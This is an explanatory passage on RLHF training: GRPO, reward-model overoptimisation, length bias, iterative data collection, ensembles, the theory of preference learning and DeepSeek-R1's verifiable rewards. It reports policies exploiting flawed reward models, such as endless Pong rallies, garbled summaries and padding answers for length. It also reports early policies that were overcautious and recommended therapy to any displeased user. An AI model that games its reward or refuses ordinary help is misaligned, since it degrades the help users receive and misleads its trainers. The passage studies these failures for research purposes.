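| 2.0 | 1.33 | 1.54 |

Dividing by the standard deviation puts easy and hard prompts on the same scale, and it prevents learning from slowing down when a reward model's scores are close together. It can also magnify meaningless differences. If four responses score 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 and 1.01, GRPO gives the last an advantage of 1.41, almost as large as the advantage of the response that scored 2.0 in the example above. With a reward model that is right about three times in four, a gap of 0.01 is probably noise.

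Both methods lose some of PPO's precision because every token in a response receives the same advantage from the score, so "and stuff" gains as much as the words that explained the scattering. They also need several responses per prompt, so a batch of 512 responses covers only 128 prompts at four responses each, rather than 512 at one each. If all the responses in a group score the same, the scores provide no signal about which is better, whereas comparing them with a value network's estimate could still show that they were all better than usual.

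Leaving out the value network saves more memory the larger that network is. In the example with four models of 7 billion parameters each, it reduces the total from 252 to 140 gigabytes. For the largest InstructGPT model, it would have saved a much smaller share, because the value network was a small fraction of the policy's size.

None of these algorithms is best for everything. Lambert writes that GRPO is particularly popular for reasoning tasks, but that developers can tune many of the algorithms to suit a given task. He adds that the training data matters most for success. Open recipes vary, but they have been moving away from value networks. The Allen Institute for AI used PPO for Tülu 3's reinforcement learning stage in late 2024, then switched to GRPO in an update a few months later. DeepSeek used GRPO for its reasoning model R1 in 2025. Most of R1's reinforcement learning used rewards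 from checking answers, but the last stage also used scores from reward models trained on general preferences.

Several open training recipes from 2026 add another step after reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the developers of Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 each train around ten specialist models with SFT and extensive reinforcement learning, then combine them into one through multi-teacher on-policy distillation. The final model writes a response, and a specialist's probabilities show how likely each token should have been. This gives the final model a separate training signal for every token without a value network. Lambert adds that developers are far from unanimous about using this method, and that the companies behind leading models such as ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of their training.

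## Why must judging and training be repeated?

A reward model is reliable only for responses like those it learned from. As reinforcement learning changes the policy, the policy produces more and more kinds of response that no rater has judged. If the reward model scores one of these too high, each update makes that response more likely.

The three explanations of the sky from the last section can show how this goes wrong. The reward model gave them scores of 0, 1 and 2. Suppose it was right about the vague and clear explanations, but the one that scored 2 is not excellent at all. It is fluent and detailed, and it claims that the sky reflects the colour of the sea. A reward model that predicted careful raters perfectly would give the three explanations 0, 1 and −1, which we can call their true values. The table shows the best policy for the original, mistaken scores as the developers weaken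 the KL penalty:

| Policy | Vague | Clear | False | Mean score | Mean true value | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0 |
| β = 1 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.78 | 0.66 | 0.13 |
| β = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 1.01 | 0.66 | 0.48 |
| β = 0.25 | 0.01 | 0.47 | 0.52 | 1.51 | −0.05 | 2.01 |

The mean score rises from each row to the next. The true value also rises at first, because training mostly replaces vague explanations with clear ones. It peaks at about 0.69, when β is near 0.67, then falls as the policy gives the false explanation more often. At a β of 0.25, the policy has its highest mean score, but its true value is lower than before training. This is overoptimisation, which is training past the point where a rising score still means better responses.

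The original comparisons could easily have missed the problem. The reference model gives the false explanation only 1% of the time, so if raters judged 50 pairs of its responses, there is a 37% chance that none of the pairs would include it. The reward model would also look excellent in a test on such pairs, ranking only 2% of them wrongly. But the same reward model would rank 50% of pairs wrongly if they came from the policy with a β of 0.25, because the responses have changed.

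If raters judge responses from the new policy, they will see the false explanation constantly. Suppose their comparisons correct its score to −1, and the developers restart training from the reference model with a β of 0.25. The best policy then gives the clear explanation 98% of the time and has a true value of 0.98.

### Judging only at the start

Christiano and colleagues tested what happens without fresh comparisons by collecting every comparison at the beginning of training. Their usual procedure collected comparisons throughout training, at a rate that halved each time the number of training steps doubled. In the test, software made the judgements using the true number of points, so human error played no part. It made 5,500 judgements for most of the Atari games.

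The results were poor. On Pong, a simple version of table tennis, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so it kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The researchers attribute this to the reward model capturing only part of the true reward. This makes sense if early clips, from a program that could barely play, showed many missed balls and few winning shots.

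Something similar happens with text and human raters. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies to summarise Reddit posts. They used the same reward model for each policy but varied the KL penalty, so some policies moved much further from the reference model than others. Raters then compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. A little training improved the summaries, but with more training, raters liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

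The policy that had moved furthest, with a divergence of about 250 nats, was given a post about a landlord who had not repaired a fridge that broke a month earlier. Its summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???" and ended "pls halp". Its summaries of posts about a roommate's rent and a job search had almost the same wording. All three summaries still gave the rough gist of the posts, which may be part of why the reward model scored them well.

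The method is still useful. Stiennon and colleagues also trained policies with later reward models and stopped well short of this point. Raters preferred summaries from a policy with 1.3 billion parameters to human-written ones 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times as large that had only been through SFT. The reward models were also safer targets than ROUGE, an older formula that counts the words a summary shares with a human-written one. When the researchers selected summaries by ROUGE score, quality peaked sooner and at a much lower level.

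### Length as a shortcut

A reward model can also overrate responses that look less strange than the fridge summary. Raters often prefer longer answers because they contain more information, so a reward model can learn to reward length itself. Stiennon and colleagues found signs of this when they asked people to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made a summary better and shorter, other people preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

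Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much a policy gains from this shortcut. They trained versions of Llama 7B with PPO on three datasets. WebGPT has questions that need long answers, with comparisons by people. Stack has technical questions, with upvotes in place of raters. RLCD has conversations in which an AI model wrote both the better and the worse response. To separate length from everything else, the researchers sorted responses into groups of similar length and checked how much the score had risen within each group. They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at the number of tokens:

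$$R = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{length}}{L} - 1\right|$$

Here *L* is a target length, 156 tokens for WebGPT. A response of 118 tokens earns 0.76, whatever it says. The last two columns show how often AI judges preferred each policy's responses to those of the SFT model:

| Dataset | Tokens before PPO | Tokens after PPO | Score gain not due to length | PPO preferred | Length-only PPO preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
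| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 | 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A formula that does not use the words did about as well as a reward model trained on at least tens of thousands of comparisons. But Singhal and colleagues acknowledge that AI judges may themselves favour long answers. The 2% figure for WebGPT is also uncertain, because responses before and after PPO differed so much in length that few groups contained both. With a stronger KL penalty and more overlap, the figure was 15%.

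Length was also only part of the reason for the length-only policy's success. On WebGPT, its responses averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers instead sampled eight responses from the SFT model and kept the longest, the average was 141 tokens, but judges preferred these responses only 48% of the time. Training for length seems to have made the responses more descriptive as well. The researchers suggest that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetition, which is an easy way to add tokens but would move the policy far from the reference model. On RLCD, the length-only policy won 64% of the time with the penalty and 51% without it, even though removing the penalty made its responses much longer.

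No remedy for the shortcut worked on all three datasets. On WebGPT, balancing the comparisons so that longer responses won no more often than shorter ones removed the link between score and length. But it also cut the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, little better than guessing. Adjusting the scores during PPO worked better on that dataset. It reduced the average length to 128 tokens, and judges liked the responses almost as much as those from ordinary PPO.

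### Measuring the rise and fall

Plotting how quality changes during training takes a huge number of judgements, and human ones are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model and treated its scores as the truth. They used this "gold" model to compare 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on most of these comparisons. They optimised a policy against each proxy and could check the policy's gold score at any point without asking human raters.

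The gold score rose and then fell in a regular way. Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence between the policy and the model it started from. Two formulas fit the gain in the gold score, one for reinforcement learning and one for best-of-*n* sampling:

$$R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(a - b\ln d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The numbers *a* and *b* differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, *a* measures how quickly quality improves at first, and *b* how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back down. Setting the slope to zero gives the peak:

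| Method | Peak at *d* = | Gold score at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | *e*<sup>*a*/*b* − 1</sup> | *b* × *d* |
| Best-of-*n* | *a*/2*b* | *a*²/4*b* |

Suppose that for reinforcement learning *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.4. The gold score peaks when *d* is 4.48, a divergence of 20 nats, after rising by 1.79. At 148 nats the whole gain is gone, and beyond that the policy is worse than when it started.

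Gao and colleagues chose the formula for best-of-*n* after seeing results for up to 1,000 responses per prompt, and it then predicted results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller *b*, so more optimisation was possible before the gold score fell. Once there were at least about 2,000 comparisons, adding new ones also helped, but training on the same ones four times made no difference to the gold score. A larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from optimisation, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence.

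The researchers also tested the KL penalty. At a given divergence, a policy trained with the penalty had a higher proxy score than one trained without it, but the same gold score. The penalty made the policy settle at a smaller divergence, much as stopping training early would have done. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding could depend heavily on their training settings. The finding also conflicts with the RLCD result above, in which the penalty greatly changed what the policy learned. The penalty may have less effect when the proxy has learned something about quality than when it is a formula that only counts tokens.

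### How far a fixed set of comparisons can go

Gao and colleagues could not find an equally tidy rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If raters make *M* comparisons and the policy may move at most *K* nats from the reference model, the gain in true value grows roughly in proportion to:

$$\sqrt{\min(\ln M,\; K)}$$

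The smaller of *K* and ln *M* sets the limit. If *K* is smaller, the policy has not moved far enough to use all the information in the comparisons. If ln *M* is smaller, letting the policy move further gains nothing and risks overoptimisation. The allowance *K* should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

Once the amount of data limits the gain, adding more helps slowly. The gain grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, so it multiplies the gain by √2, or about 1.4. This is because choosing a good response from comparisons is like looking for the tallest person in a crowd. If heights follow a bell curve, the tallest of a thousand people will typically be about 3.2 standard deviations above average, and the tallest of a million only about 4.9.

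The exact upper limit in the paper is slightly more generous:

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\; \ln(1 + 2pM)\big)}$$

Here σ measures how widely the true values of responses vary, and *p* is the share of all responses that would be relevant to a given prompt. If *p* is 1%, going from a thousand to a million comparisons raises the limit by a factor of 1.8 instead of 1.4. The proof assumes that true values follow a bell curve and that developers choose which pairs to compare without knowing anything about the quality of the responses.

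To test the rule, Aouad and colleagues used a reward model with 70 billion parameters as the judge and trained proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve explained 95% to 99% of the variation in the best gain each proxy achieved. It kept its shape when they added enough random error to flip a third of the judgements. But they fitted the curve with an added constant, so the factor of 1.4 comes from the theory, not from the measured gains. A curve based on ln *M* instead of its square root fitted almost as well, and it would predict larger gains from very large datasets.

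Both studies are limited by their use of a simulated judge. Unlike people, a gold reward model does not tire or contradict itself. As a language model, it may also make the same mistakes as the proxies, which would make them look more reliable than they are. Gao and colleagues give an example of the gold model being wrong, using the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The proxy scored a sponge highest among ten answers and a tornado highest among a hundred, and the gold model rightly scored the tornado much lower than the sponge. Among 30,000 answers, the one the proxy scored highest described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability", and the gold model wrongly scored this above the sponge. If people judged the answers, the decline could therefore begin earlier than these curves suggest.

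Aouad and colleagues also didn't train any policies. They selected or reweighted responses that a fixed model had already written. Their values of *K* are therefore a poor guide for PPO, which Gao and colleagues found produces far more divergence than best-of-*n* for the same improvement. Because raters in the theory never see responses from an improved policy, the slow growth applies to a dataset collected in advance. Aouad and colleagues leave adaptive collection, where earlier results determine what raters see next, to future work.

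### Repeating the loop in practice

Developers already collect comparisons this way. The best documented early example is Anthropic's, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). About once a week, the company had raters talk to its best current policy and compare the responses. It added these comparisons to the existing ones, trained a new reward model on them all and used that model to train a new policy. Keeping the old comparisons makes sense because each new policy started from the initial model, which still wrote the kinds of response that raters had judged earlier.

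The researchers had seen why judging and training might need to be repeated when they split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy on one model's scores and used the other model to check the policy's progress. The two models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the model used for training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. This check requires no new judgements, but it misses any error that both halves of the data produce.

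Policies trained with the weekly data did better, but they also had more data and improved training settings. For a fairer test, Bai and colleagues trained two policies on about 44,000 comparisons each. One used only comparisons between responses from early models. For the other, about a third of the comparisons came from early models, a third were between responses that a reward model had already picked out as good, and a third came from the weekly policies. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture. This is good evidence that the source of comparisons matters, not just the number. However, the test used only one pair of training runs, and it didn't separate the effect of the weekly data from that of the preselected responses.

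Repeated training can also make responses so similar that raters see little difference between them. To keep some variety, Anthropic let raters talk to several versions of the policy at once, taken from different weeks and points in training. The comparisons still became harder. The final reward model predicted 74% of raters' choices between responses from early models, but only 67% of those between responses from the weekly policies.

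Meta followed a similar schedule for its open models. For Llama 2, in 2023, it collected comparisons in weekly batches and trained five successive versions with RLHF. For Llama 3, in 2024, it ran six rounds, using DPO instead of PPO. In each round, it collected new comparisons of responses from its latest models. The same cycle works outside text. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes two rounds of training for an agent that builds towers in a virtual room. The first round began with 55,000 attempts by an agent that had learned only by imitating people. For the second, the researchers added feedback on the newly trained agent and updated the reward model.

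All these examples use a few large batches, whereas the simulated robots' reward model was updated continually. The practical reason, according to *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (2024), is that updating a large language model is expensive. In each round of the paper's procedure, developers update two policies using all the comparisons so far, sample one response from each policy for every new prompt, and ask for a judgement on each pair of responses. Judging is costly too. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a survey, calls the repeated procedure effective but expensive and slow.

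AI judges make it practical to repeat judging and training in short rounds. In *CAFE* (2026), a method for training AI agents that search for information, the same 7-billion-parameter model is both the agent and its critic. Each cycle trains the agent by reinforcement learning for 100 steps, then updates the model once on preferred and rejected examples from recent attempts. The cycle runs five times, and the reinforcement learning stage takes about two days on eight processors. On-policy distillation, used in recipes such as Nemotron 3 Ultra's, also relies on fresh responses from the model being trained. The companies behind the leading chatbots have not made public how often they collect fresh human comparisons.

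### What another round can and cannot fix

A new round works well on errors like the false explanation of the sky, which was rare when raters made the first comparisons and common afterwards. Gao and colleagues use their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers divide the same total distance *d* into *k* equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold score should be:

$$R = d\,(a - b\ln d + b\ln k)$$

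With the earlier values of *a* and *b*, one round that covers a *d* of 4.48 gains 1.79, while two rounds that each cover half that distance gain 3.03 in total. The estimate assumes that each new reward model is as good as the last and that the distances add up. The researchers did not test either assumption and expect the formula to fail when the rounds are very short.

In this calculation, new rounds leave *a* unchanged, and part of the disappointment in RLHF comes from there. Suppose each score is the true value plus random noise, that both follow a bell curve around zero, and that the noise has half the variance of the true values. The responses with the highest scores will then tend to be ones with lucky noise. On average, a response that scores 3 has a true value of:

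$$3 \times \frac{1}{1 + 0.5} = 2$$

Noise of this kind makes a policy worse than its score suggests, but a higher score still means a better response, so the noise cannot explain why quality falls. Quality falls only when the score becomes misleading on unfamiliar responses, and fresh comparisons reveal these errors. To reduce the noise, developers need a more accurate reward model, which might come from more data, a larger network or more careful raters.

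Another round also won't help if the raters are answering the wrong question. To find their model's weaknesses, Bai and colleagues asked raters to provoke harmful responses and, at each step, to choose the *more* harmful of two responses. The reward model learned what to avoid, but its training data contained few examples of a thoughtful reply to a dangerous request. Some early policies were then overcautious and recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure. More comparisons of the same kind would have taught the model little about better replies. The researchers partly solved the problem by training on a larger share of ordinary requests, and planned to ask raters for the best response in future. New judgements will also repeat any mistake that raters make consistently.

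### Stopping early, ensembles and cautious scores

Developers can also limit the damage without collecting a new dataset of comparisons. The simplest way is to stop training before quality falls. In the example with the sky, stopping at the best point gives a true value of 0.69, compared with −0.05 when training goes too far and the 0.98 possible with a corrected reward model. It is hard to know when to stop because the reward model's score keeps rising even after quality starts to fall. To find the right point, raters can compare versions of the policy saved during training, which takes far fewer judgements than a new dataset, or developers can use a second reward model, as Anthropic did.

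A strong KL penalty limits the damage in much the same way and has a similar drawback. When Singhal and colleagues tripled the penalty on WebGPT, the average response shrank from 230 tokens to 120, but AI judges preferred the resulting responses to those from ordinary PPO only 45% of the time. Anthropic instead used a weak penalty, with β set to 0.001, and relied on fresh comparisons. The divergence was usually below 100 nats, so the penalty lowered the score by less than 0.1, and Bai and colleagues say it might have been wholly unnecessary.

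Developers can also train several reward models and look at where their scores differ. Suppose three models score the false explanation 2, 0.5 and −1, and all three score the clear one 1. The false explanation averages 0.5, which already ranks it below the clear one. A pessimistic developer would use the lowest score, −1. But the scores may differ just as much for a rare response that really is excellent, and a policy trained on the lowest score will not learn to write it.

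In 2017, Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward models and used the differences between their predictions to decide which clips to show people. Choosing clips this way was meant to get more out of each judgement, but on some tasks it gave worse results than choosing at random. For language models, Aouad and colleagues cite several studies in which ensembles or pessimistic scores reduced overoptimisation. They also cite a proof that, in a simplified setting, training on a pessimistic estimate of the reward can succeed where training on the ordinary estimate fails. The proof requires the comparisons to cover the kinds of response a good policy would produce, but early comparisons often lack such responses.

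Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in 2023 that ensembles reduce the problem but do not eliminate it, because their members can share the same errors. If all three reward models have learned from the same comparisons that longer answers are better, they will all overrate a long answer, and the lowest of their scores will be almost as high as the average.

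## How does RLHF differ from trial-and-error learning with a known reward?

A program that learns Pong from the game's own score doesn't need fresh judgements. The game counts points by the same rule in the millionth match as in the first, however strangely the program plays. A reward model becomes less reliable as the policy moves away from the responses that raters judged. The main differences between RLHF and ordinary reinforcement learning come from where the reward originates:

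| | Known reward | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A rule in a game, simulator or test | A reward model trained on comparisons |
| Cost of one more reward | Usually very little | Very little from the reward model, but some of a person's time for each new comparison |
| During training | Stays the same | Changes whenever developers update the reward model |
| Possible errors | The rule may not match what its author wanted | Raters and the reward model can both be wrong |
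| Room to explore | The reward sets no limit | Only where the reward model is still accurate |

A reward that changes during training affects the choice of algorithm. Christiano and colleagues used policy gradient methods partly because they cope well with such changes. For the simulated robots, they changed only one of the usual settings, a bonus that encourages varied actions, because a program that settles on one behaviour too early may miss another that a later version of the reward model would score higher.

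Exploration also carries a different risk in RLHF. An odd move that wins more points in Pong is a useful discovery, but an odd response that gets a high score in RLHF may be either a discovery or a mistake by the reward model, and the score alone isn't enough to tell which.

### Why a person can't judge every attempt

Each Atari run in the 2017 experiments lasted 50 million timesteps, or about 926 hours of play at 15 steps a second. The clips that people compared were 25 steps long, so a run contains two million clips, or a million pairs. At four seconds a pair, judging them all would take about 1,100 hours and cost around $8,000 at the US minimum wage. Training took about a day, so 46 people would have to work day and night to judge every pair in that time.

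The researchers instead asked for 5,500 comparisons, which covered at most 0.55% of the play, and the reward model scored the rest. They estimated that 5,000 comparisons cost about $36 in labour and a run cost about $25 in computing. Because these costs were already similar, they saw diminishing returns in reducing the number of comparisons further.

Language models make fewer attempts, but each one takes longer to read. InstructGPT's policy generated about 256,000 responses during reinforcement learning. At a minute each, raters would need nearly 4,300 hours to judge them. They would have to start again if the developers repeated the run with a different KL penalty, whereas the same reward model can be used for both runs.

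### Hiding the score from the program

To measure how much a program loses by learning from human choices, Christiano and colleagues used tasks that had a true score, unlike the backflip, and hid that score from the program. They blacked out the points on the Atari screen. They also stopped episodes from ending when a robot fell over, because the program would have learned from the ending that falling was bad. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of each task and played each Atari game for five minutes before judging it.

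On eight simulated robot tasks, programs that learned from 700 comparisons did nearly as well as programs that learned from the true score, although their progress was less steady. With 1,400 comparisons made by software, they did slightly better than programs that learned from the true score. The researchers suggest that the reward model gave credit to movements that usually come before a high score, so the program received useful feedback earlier. The human results come from one run per task, while the others average five, so small differences between them mean little.

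The results on seven Atari games were mixed. When software made the choices, 3,300 comparisons were enough to match or nearly match training on the true score in BeamRider and Pong. On Seaquest and Qbert, the program learned more slowly but eventually came close. It never caught up on Space Invaders or Breakout, though it still improved a lot. People's choices usually worked about as well as the software's or slightly worse, with two exceptions.

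In the racing game Enduro, a program learned better from people's choices between clips than from the true score. Players earn points by overtaking, but a program that steers at random rarely passes another car, so the score gives it little to learn from. Software that compares clips by their points has the same difficulty, because it records a tie if neither clip earns any. A person can see that one car is catching up with the car ahead, and the contractors who compared the clips tended to reward any such progress. However, the program that learned from the true score used an algorithm called A3C. An older one, DQN, learned about as well from the true score as the new program did from people. The human choices therefore made up for A3C's difficulty with exploring this game, and the result doesn't show that a known reward is generally worse.

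The other exception was Qbert, a game about hopping between blocks to change their colour. With 5,500 human comparisons, the program never learned to finish the first level. The researchers suspect that the clips, which lasted less than two seconds, were too confusing for people to judge. The program did much better when trained on the software's choices, which suggests that the human judgements were the problem, although this too was a single run.

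Later tests found that wrong judgements can seriously impair training. *B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021) simulated people with particular faults and used their choices to train robots on two walking and two manipulation tasks. For instance, one simulated person reversed 10% of choices, and another gave more weight to the end of each clip. Two leading methods, one of them an updated version of the 2017 approach, did fairly well when the choices were correct but often poorly when some were wrong. On the harder walking task, though, results improved when the simulated person called close pairs a tie or skipped pairs in which neither clip was good. InstructGPT's raters disagreed on more than a quarter of comparisons, so they may be more like the faulty simulated people than like one who always chose correctly.

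### Is it harder to learn from preferences in theory?

A comparison shows which of two rewards is higher but not what either reward is, so it contains less information than the rewards themselves. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, prove that learning from comparisons is nevertheless often hardly any more difficult than learning from known rewards.

Their method places an interface between the raters and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. The interface keeps a set of all the reward functions that fit the raters' answers so far. When the algorithm needs a reward for a new attempt, the interface checks whether these functions roughly agree on how much better or worse it is than one fixed attempt. If they do, it returns that value without asking anyone. If they don't, raters compare the two attempts several times, and the interface turns the share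 of wins into a reward. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a new attempt that wins 73% of the time has a reward of:

$$\ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0$$

The interface then removes the functions that don't fit this answer.

With this method, the algorithm needs no more attempts than it would with a known reward. Leaving out some slowly growing terms, the number of questions for raters grows at most in proportion to:

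$$\frac{d^2}{\alpha^2 g^2}$$

Here *d* measures how complicated the reward function might be, and *g* is the size of the reward errors that the algorithm can tolerate. The number of attempts doesn't appear in the limit on questions, so the limit is about the same for an algorithm that needs a million attempts as for one that needs a thousand, if both tolerate the same errors.

The remaining term, α, is the smallest slope of the curve that turns a gap in reward into a probability of being preferred. The Bradley-Terry curve has a slope of 0.25 when the gap is 0 but only 0.0066 when it is 5. Allowing for gaps of 5 therefore raises the limit on questions about 1,400 times. When raters almost always choose the same attempt, their answers provide little information about how much better that attempt is.

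Perfectly consistent raters can even make learning impossible. Suppose a program can either take a middling result for certain or gamble on an equal chance of a good result and a bad one. If the bad result is worth 0 and the good one 1, the program should gamble if the middling result is worth 0.4 but play safe if it is worth 0.6. A rater who always picks the better result gives the same answers in both cases. Raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model would prefer the middling result to the bad one about 60% of the time in the first case and 65% in the second, so asking enough times would reveal the difference. Wang and colleagues prove that learning can also be impossible if nobody knows the shape of the curve relating the difference in worth between two results to the chance that a rater prefers one over the other.

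Some preferences don't fit any reward function. For example, raters might prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. The goal in the same paper is then a policy, possibly a random mixture, that raters would prefer to any other policy at least half the time. Finding it means solving a two-player game, which existing reinforcement learning methods can do under certain conditions.

The main proof assumes that the true reward function is among the candidates and that raters' choices follow a known curve. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly for people judging text, and nobody could track every reward function a large neural network might represent. Standard RLHF instead fits a single reward model, often before reinforcement learning begins. Wang and colleagues point out that without good existing data, fitting it beforehand requires collecting examples that cover good behaviour, which is at least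 as hard as the original exploration problem.

### One prompt, one response, one score

Language models avoid some of the usual difficulties of reinforcement learning. In Enduro, steering left changes what the player sees next, and a mistake can cause a crash several seconds later. The standard description of such a problem is a Markov decision process. At each step *t*, the program is in a state *x*<sub>*t*</sub> and takes an action *y*<sub>*t*</sub>, which earns a reward and influences the next state. The goal is to maximise the total reward, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ:

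$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, r(x_t, y_t)\Big]$$

In the usual form of RLHF, the policy receives a prompt, writes a response and gets a score, which ends the episode. The next prompt is unrelated to the last one. As Liu, Shi and Sun explain, many RLHF methods therefore aim only for the highest average score per response, with no later rewards to add up.

RLHF with one response per prompt is a contextual bandit problem, named after "one-armed bandit" slot machines. The prompt is the context, and the whole response counts as one action, like pulling one lever. Although a response consists of many tokens, each token only extends the text, and nothing else changes while the model writes.

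This simplification makes comparisons more informative. The robot in the 2017 experiments couldn't return to an earlier position on demand, so the two clips a person compared usually started from different positions. A language model can answer the same prompt repeatedly, so raters can compare responses to the same request. GRPO also relies on this when it compares each response with others to the same prompt.

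The policy also starts with an advantage, because after SFT it already writes plausible answers, whereas the robot began by moving at random. Learning is still difficult because the number of possible responses is enormous, and the policy will never try most of them.

The single-step description no longer fits when a model searches the web or runs code as an agent, because the results change what it should do next. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) treats language model training as a full Markov decision process. It covers ways to encourage exploration, such as sampling less predictable tokens, rewarding the model for trying something new and choosing the order of training tasks.

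### Is RLHF really reinforcement learning?

In August 2024, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued that RLHF barely counts as reinforcement learning (RL). "RL is powerful. RLHF is not," he wrote in *RLHF is just barely RL*. He compared RLHF with AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which learned from who won its games against itself and eventually surpassed the best human players.

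Karpathy imagined training AlphaGo with RLHF instead, using a reward model that imitated people's "vibe check" of perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions. He expected this to fail because people's impressions of a position are only a rough guide to who will win, and because the program would soon find bad positions that the reward model scored highly by accident.

He saw the same weaknesses in language models. A policy might start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because the reward model gives this a high score. Developers can add such cases to the training data, but the policy will find others, so they have to stop after a few hundred or thousand steps. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning was similarly short, at about 500 batches.

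Karpathy still considered RLHF useful, partly because choosing the best of several poems is easier than writing a good one. He also thought RLHF could reduce invented facts, if the reward model was good enough to detect them.

Whether RLHF counts as reinforcement learning depends partly on the definition. It qualifies if reinforcement learning means trying outputs and making those with high rewards more likely, because that definition doesn't require an exact reward. RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* similarly explains that training with programmed checks replaces the reward model but leaves the rest of the loop the same. Karpathy's criticism is therefore mainly about the reward, not the learning algorithm.

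The endless Pong rallies and the garbled fridge summaries support Karpathy's view that a policy can exploit a reward model, but Enduro shows that human judgements can sometimes guide exploration better than the game's own score. Lambert responds to a related criticism, that RLHF is "just style transfer", by arguing that style is central to RLHF's value and affects both a model's abilities and the user's experience. This is a good reason to use RLHF, but it doesn't answer the objection that training has to stop early.

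Karpathy also wrote that nobody had convincingly shown large-scale reinforcement learning with real rewards on open-ended language tasks. He asked what objective reward there could be for summarising an article, telling a joke or answering a slightly ambiguous question about installing software. DeepSeek published its R1 results within six months, but on tasks where a program could check the answer.

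### DeepSeek-R1 and rewards from checks

A verifiable reward comes from a check, such as comparing an answer with a known one or running a unit test, a short program that tests whether code works. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used such rewards for mathematics, coding and logical reasoning. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a specified format, such as inside a box, so that software could compare it with the correct one. The model earned a second, equally weighted reward for placing its reasoning between the right markers.

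DeepSeek chose not to use neural reward models for these tasks because it had found that policies learn to exploit them during large-scale reinforcement learning. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned from the checks without any SFT. For R1 itself, DeepSeek added more stages, which the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) sets out in a later version:

| Stage | Training | Source of examples or reward |
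|---|---|---|
| 1 | SFT | A small set of worked solutions |
| 2 | GRPO on reasoning tasks | Checks on accuracy, format and consistent language |
| 3 | SFT | About 800,000 examples, including selected responses from stage 2 |
| 4 | GRPO on all kinds of task | Checks for reasoning, reward models for helpfulness and safety |

The reward models were used only at the end, once the model could reason well. A check can confirm that the solution to an equation is right, but no similar test shows whether advice is considerate or an explanation is helpful.

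The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty becomes much simpler when the reward is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. If the reference model answers a prompt correctly with probability *R*<sub>0</sub>, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) shows that, under certain assumptions, training leads to an accuracy of:

$$R = \frac{R_0}{R_0 + (1-R_0)\,e^{-1/\beta}}$$

In other words, training multiplies the odds of a correct answer by *e*<sup>1/β</sup>, which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and 55 when it is 0.25:

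| Accuracy before training | Accuracy after, β = 1 | Accuracy after, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 98% |
| 10% | 23% | 86% |
| 1% | 3% | 36% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% |

*How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026) summarises an unresolved dispute related to the last row. Some researchers think verifiable rewards mainly make a model use its existing abilities more often. Others report that after long training, a model can solve problems that the original model failed even after many attempts. The formula alone can't settle this, because a model that fails a thousand times may still have a tiny chance of success. Practice on easier problems might also raise that chance before the model first solves the hard one.

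Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, extend the doubts about RLHF to verifiable rewards. They argue that R1's training is also a contextual bandit problem, because the model answers one prompt, receives one reward at the end and gives every token equal credit. If a share *p* of the responses in a group are correct, GRPO gives the correct and wrong responses these advantages:

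$$A_{\text{correct}} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}} \qquad\qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = -\sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

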